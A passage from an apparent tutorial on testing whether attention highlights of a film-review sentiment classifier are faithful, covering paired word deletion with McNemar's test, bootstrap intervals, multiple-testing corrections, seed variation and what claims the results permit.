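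A classifier that fails step 2 or 3 can still go on to step 5. For "a dull film.", classifier A gave nearly the same output under any attention weights, yet its label depended on "dull". Step 3 also gives the sign of the highlighted position's score, which a heat map doesn't show. If that score favours the other label, nobody should present the highlight as support for the prediction.

### Removing words from 500 reviews (step 5)

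All the numbers in this example are invented. The company takes 500 film reviews that it did not use in training or in any earlier choice. Before seeing any outputs, it picks a matched control word in each review. It deletes the most highlighted word from each review and runs the classifier. Then it restores that word, deletes the control word and runs the classifier again.

| | Removing the control flips the label | Removing the control does not | Total |
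|---|---|---|---|
| **Removing the top word flips the label** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Removing the top word does not** | 22 | 408 | 430 |
| **Total** | 32 | 468 | 500 |

Removing the top word flips 14% of the labels and removing the control flips 6.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The comparison is paired because both removals use the same reviews, so a few reviews on which the classifier was unsure can't skew the result by ending up in only one group.

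McNemar's test is the usual test for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the 418 reviews in which both removals had the same outcome. If top words and controls mattered equally, each of the other 82 reviews would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The statistic measures how far the split is from even:

(60 − 22)² / (60 + 22) = 1,444 / 82 = 17.6

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one as high as 17.6 about three times in 100,000.

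The choice between versions of the test matters more when few reviews differ. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The formula above exceeded its nominal 5% rate of false alarms in 29% of the scenarios, though its highest rate was 5.4%. The exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, was so conservative that it often missed real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value and never exceeded 5% in these scenarios. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI models, also describes mid-p as often preferred for small and moderate samples. For the 500 reviews, mid-p gives a p-value of 0.00002, so the choice of version makes no difference here.

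The company uses a bootstrap interval to estimate how large the difference is, which a p-value doesn't show. It draws 500 reviews at random from its 500, allowing repeats and keeping each review's two outcomes together, and computes the difference again. It does this 2,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results, which runs from about 4 to 11 points.

The review is the unit in this calculation because repeated measurements of one review are not independent evidence. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which compares LIME with SHAP, resamples whole cases for the same reason. If the company tests five controls per review, it should first average their results within each review. If it has ten reviews of each film, it should resample films rather than reviews.

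Because flips are a coarse measure, the company should also compare the drops in probability, using either a bootstrap interval or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size.

### Why the average does not settle a single review

The test shows that top words matter more than controls across the 500 reviews, but removing the top word leaves the label unchanged in 430 of them (86%). So the claim "without this word, the label would have been different" is probably false for a review picked at random.

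The company can look up what happened in a particular review, but the result needs careful interpretation. In 60 reviews, the label flipped only when the top word was removed. In another 22, it flipped only when the control word, which was not highlighted, was removed. So perhaps a third of the 60 flips would have happened with the removal of any similar word, and the table can't show which ones.

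For example, the classifier might give "A quiet little drama, mostly charming" a 0.53 probability of being positive. Deleting the highlighted word, "charming", lowers the probability to 0.48 and changes the label, while deleting the control, "quiet", lowers it only to 0.51. But deleting "little" instead lowers it to 0.47. The original probability was so close to 0.5 that almost any edit could change the label, so this result is weak evidence that the highlighted word drives it.

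A review in which nothing flipped can mislead in the opposite direction:

| Version of the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "a charming and clever film with one dull scene" | 0.94 |
| Without "charming", the top word | 0.81 |
| Without "clever", the matched control | 0.84 |
| Without both | 0.38 |
| "charming" alone | 0.88 |

This review is one of the 408, but "charming" still matters a good deal to its label. Either adjective is enough to keep the label positive, so removing only one changes little. The control word was a poor choice here because it carried the same evidence as the top word.

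*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the simplest case of this kind, a system that outputs 1 if A or B is 1, where A and B are both copies of the input. An explanation that keeps only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one that keeps only B. The two are equally short, so preferring the shortest explanation doesn't decide between them. Setting A and B separately shows that both matter. In the review, putting either adjective back into the version that lacks both restores the positive label. The accurate report is that either word suffices, and naming only the darker word would be arbitrary.

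A claim about one review therefore needs the probabilities themselves, several controls, a joint deletion of words with similar meanings, and a run on the highlighted words alone. The drop from 0.94 to 0.81 needs no significance test, because a trained classifier gives the same answer every time. Statistics come in only when someone says that the word stands out from the others. A simple p-value for that is

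p = (1 + number of controls with at least as large an effect) / (number of controls + 1)

With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. An average SST sentence has 19 tokens, so even if every other token serves as a control, p can't go below 1/19, or 0.053. Texts this short don't contain enough words to show at the 5% level that one of them is exceptional.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found a similar problem when they compared words highlighted by attention with random sets of the same size. They kept each set, removed the rest of the text and measured how much of BERT's prediction remained. The highlighted words preserved significantly more of the prediction than random sets in 33% of 500 IMDB reviews but in none of 500 SST sentences.

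### Choosing the number of words

When a display highlights several words, the number tested can reverse the verdict. Basu and Chakraborty define the win rate as the share of random sets of words that the highlighted words beat. They count a rate above 60% as faithful and one below 50% as worse than random. For GPT-2's attention on German texts, the win rate was 47% with the top 10% of words and 67% with the top 50%.

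Anyone who tries five settings on the test reviews and reports the best one will sometimes find an effect where none exists. If the five tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. The company should use a separate set of reviews to choose the number of words, the neutral replacements and the rule for matching controls. It should then fix those choices and run the test once on the 500 test reviews.

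The procedure may still include several planned tests, say one for each label. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is no longer significant. It remains valid even when the tests use the same reviews. For hundreds of single-review tests, Basu and Chakraborty use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the positive results.

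### Variation between texts and between seeds

The interval of 4 to 11 points applies to one classifier on other reviews like these 500, and can't be used to predict what a retrained classifier would do. Suppose the company retrains with different seeds, repeats step 5 on the same reviews, and finds differences of 7.6, 9.0, 6.8, 1.2 and 8.4 points across its five classifiers, with a mean of 6.6.

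Treating the data as 2,500 independent reviews gives an interval of roughly 5 to 8 points, and three of the five runs fall outside it. Treating each run as one observation gives 2.7 to 10.5 points, which represents the training method more fairly but still ignores variation from the choice of the 500 reviews. With so few runs, it is best to report all five numbers, since the 1.2 is the most interesting result.

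A claim about the training method in general has to allow for variation in both the training seeds and the test examples. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) resampled the seeds and the examples separately, then combined them in each round. They used this procedure to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 training runs for each. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, which would have suggested a clear improvement, but it was 0.053 when they resampled only the examples and 0.132 when they resampled both.

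### A second replacement and a planted cue (steps 6 and 7)

Deleting a word leaves an odd text, so the company repeats the test with several neutral words in its place. Suppose the top word alone now flips 45 labels and the control alone flips 14. On average, the top word still has more effect than the control. But if only 38 reviews are in both this group of 45 and the earlier group of 60, the company can make claims about individual reviews that hold under both methods only for those 38.

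The two methods can also give opposite results. Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with filling the gaps with words from other texts, after removing words that give away the label. For the language model Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention's win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with filled gaps. On IMDB, deletion gave the lower rate, 71% compared with 92%. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the method moved five across their 55% threshold for positive evidence. These models average attention over many heads, so the figures don't carry over to a BiLSTM, but a BiLSTM test still needs a second method.

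The planted cue should resemble the fault the company fears. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". No single word in that phrase gives the label, so a trial with one made-up token would be too easy. A cue of several ordinary words in a fixed order would be better.

This is also the time to run the whole procedure on a classifier that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It reports that simple classifiers trained on BERT's internal vectors similarly predicted sentiment better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer significantly better than the same classifiers trained on vectors from copies of BERT with random weights. A BiLSTM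 with random weights might also show a tiny advantage for top words, because a larger attention weight gives a hidden state more influence whether or not training has put anything useful in that state. If that network's highlights pass the procedure, the thresholds are too low.

### Wording that fits the results (step 8)

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the evidence they need. Observing attention weights supports words like "correlates with". Changing something and measuring the result supports "affects", but only under the conditions of the test. Claims about what would have happened in a particular case, or that a mechanism is the only one, need stronger evidence. In the paper's pilot study, a language model compared 186 claims from interpretability papers with the methods behind them and rated about half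 as worded too strongly. This figure is rough, because other language models agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was.

A small classifier has an advantage here, because anyone can rerun the same review without the word and see what happens. The table applies these distinctions to highlights:

| Pattern of results | Permitted wording | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A correctly drawn heat map and no tests | "The model attended most to the position of 'charming'" | "The model chose 'positive' because of 'charming'" |
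| Changing the weights changes the output | "The output depends on how the model distributes its attention" | "The output depends on the highlighted words" |
| Removing the word lowers the probability with both replacement methods | "Removing this word lowers the probability by 0.13" | "This word decided the label" |
| The label also flips, and few controls flip it | "Without this word, the classifier gives this review the other label" | "This word is the only reason" |
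| The highlighted words alone keep the probability high, and random sets of equal size do not | "These words suffice for the label" | "The model ignored the rest" |
| Removing either word does little, removing both does a lot | "Either word is enough to keep the label" | "Neither word matters" |
| Top words beat controls across many texts | "On average, removing the top word flips more labels than removing a similar word" | The same sentence about one text |
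| The average result also holds across seeds | "Classifiers trained this way tend to depend more on their top words than on similar words" | "Every training run will highlight the same words" |
| The two replacement methods disagree | "Deleting the word lowers the probability, but replacing it does not" | Either half alone |
| Top words do no better than controls | None | Any explanation based on the highlights |

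The sufficiency row needs its control because almost any two words will seem sufficient for a label that the classifier favours even for an empty text.

### When to withdraw the highlights

The 500 reviews look different when the company separates them by predicted label:

| Predicted label | Reviews | Only the top word flips it | Only the control flips it | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
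| Positive | 250 | 52 | 8 | 17.6 points | 12 to 23 |
| Negative | 250 | 8 | 14 | −2.4 points | −6 to 1 |

The whole advantage comes from the positive reviews. When the label is negative, removing the most highlighted word flips no more labels than removing a similar word nearby. If the company decided beforehand that an advantage of less than 3 points would not justify colouring the text, it should remove the highlights from negative reviews, however sensible they look, because the interval for those reviews lies entirely below 3 points. A footnote about the highlights' limits would not be enough, since readers will still take a dark word as the reason for the label.

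With only 25 negative reviews, the interval would have been too wide to support this decision, because it would have included both a useful advantage and no advantage. The right verdict would have been "inconclusive". In that case, the company should test more reviews and keep the highlights hidden in the meantime.

Highlights can also do worse than chance. Basu and Chakraborty found win rates below 50% in 18 of 56 English tests with deletion, four of them for attention and 14 for gradient scores. Raw scores can hide this. When Basu and Chakraborty applied comprehensiveness to the reasoning steps of large language models, the scores were often favourable simply because removing any steps damaged the output, and removing random steps did as much damage.

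The company can still show the label and its probability without colours. If people need a reason for a particular decision, it can show the measured effect of deleting each word or phrase, with a plus or minus sign, after putting that display through steps 5 to 7. The company should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the classifier or starts using it on a new kind of text.
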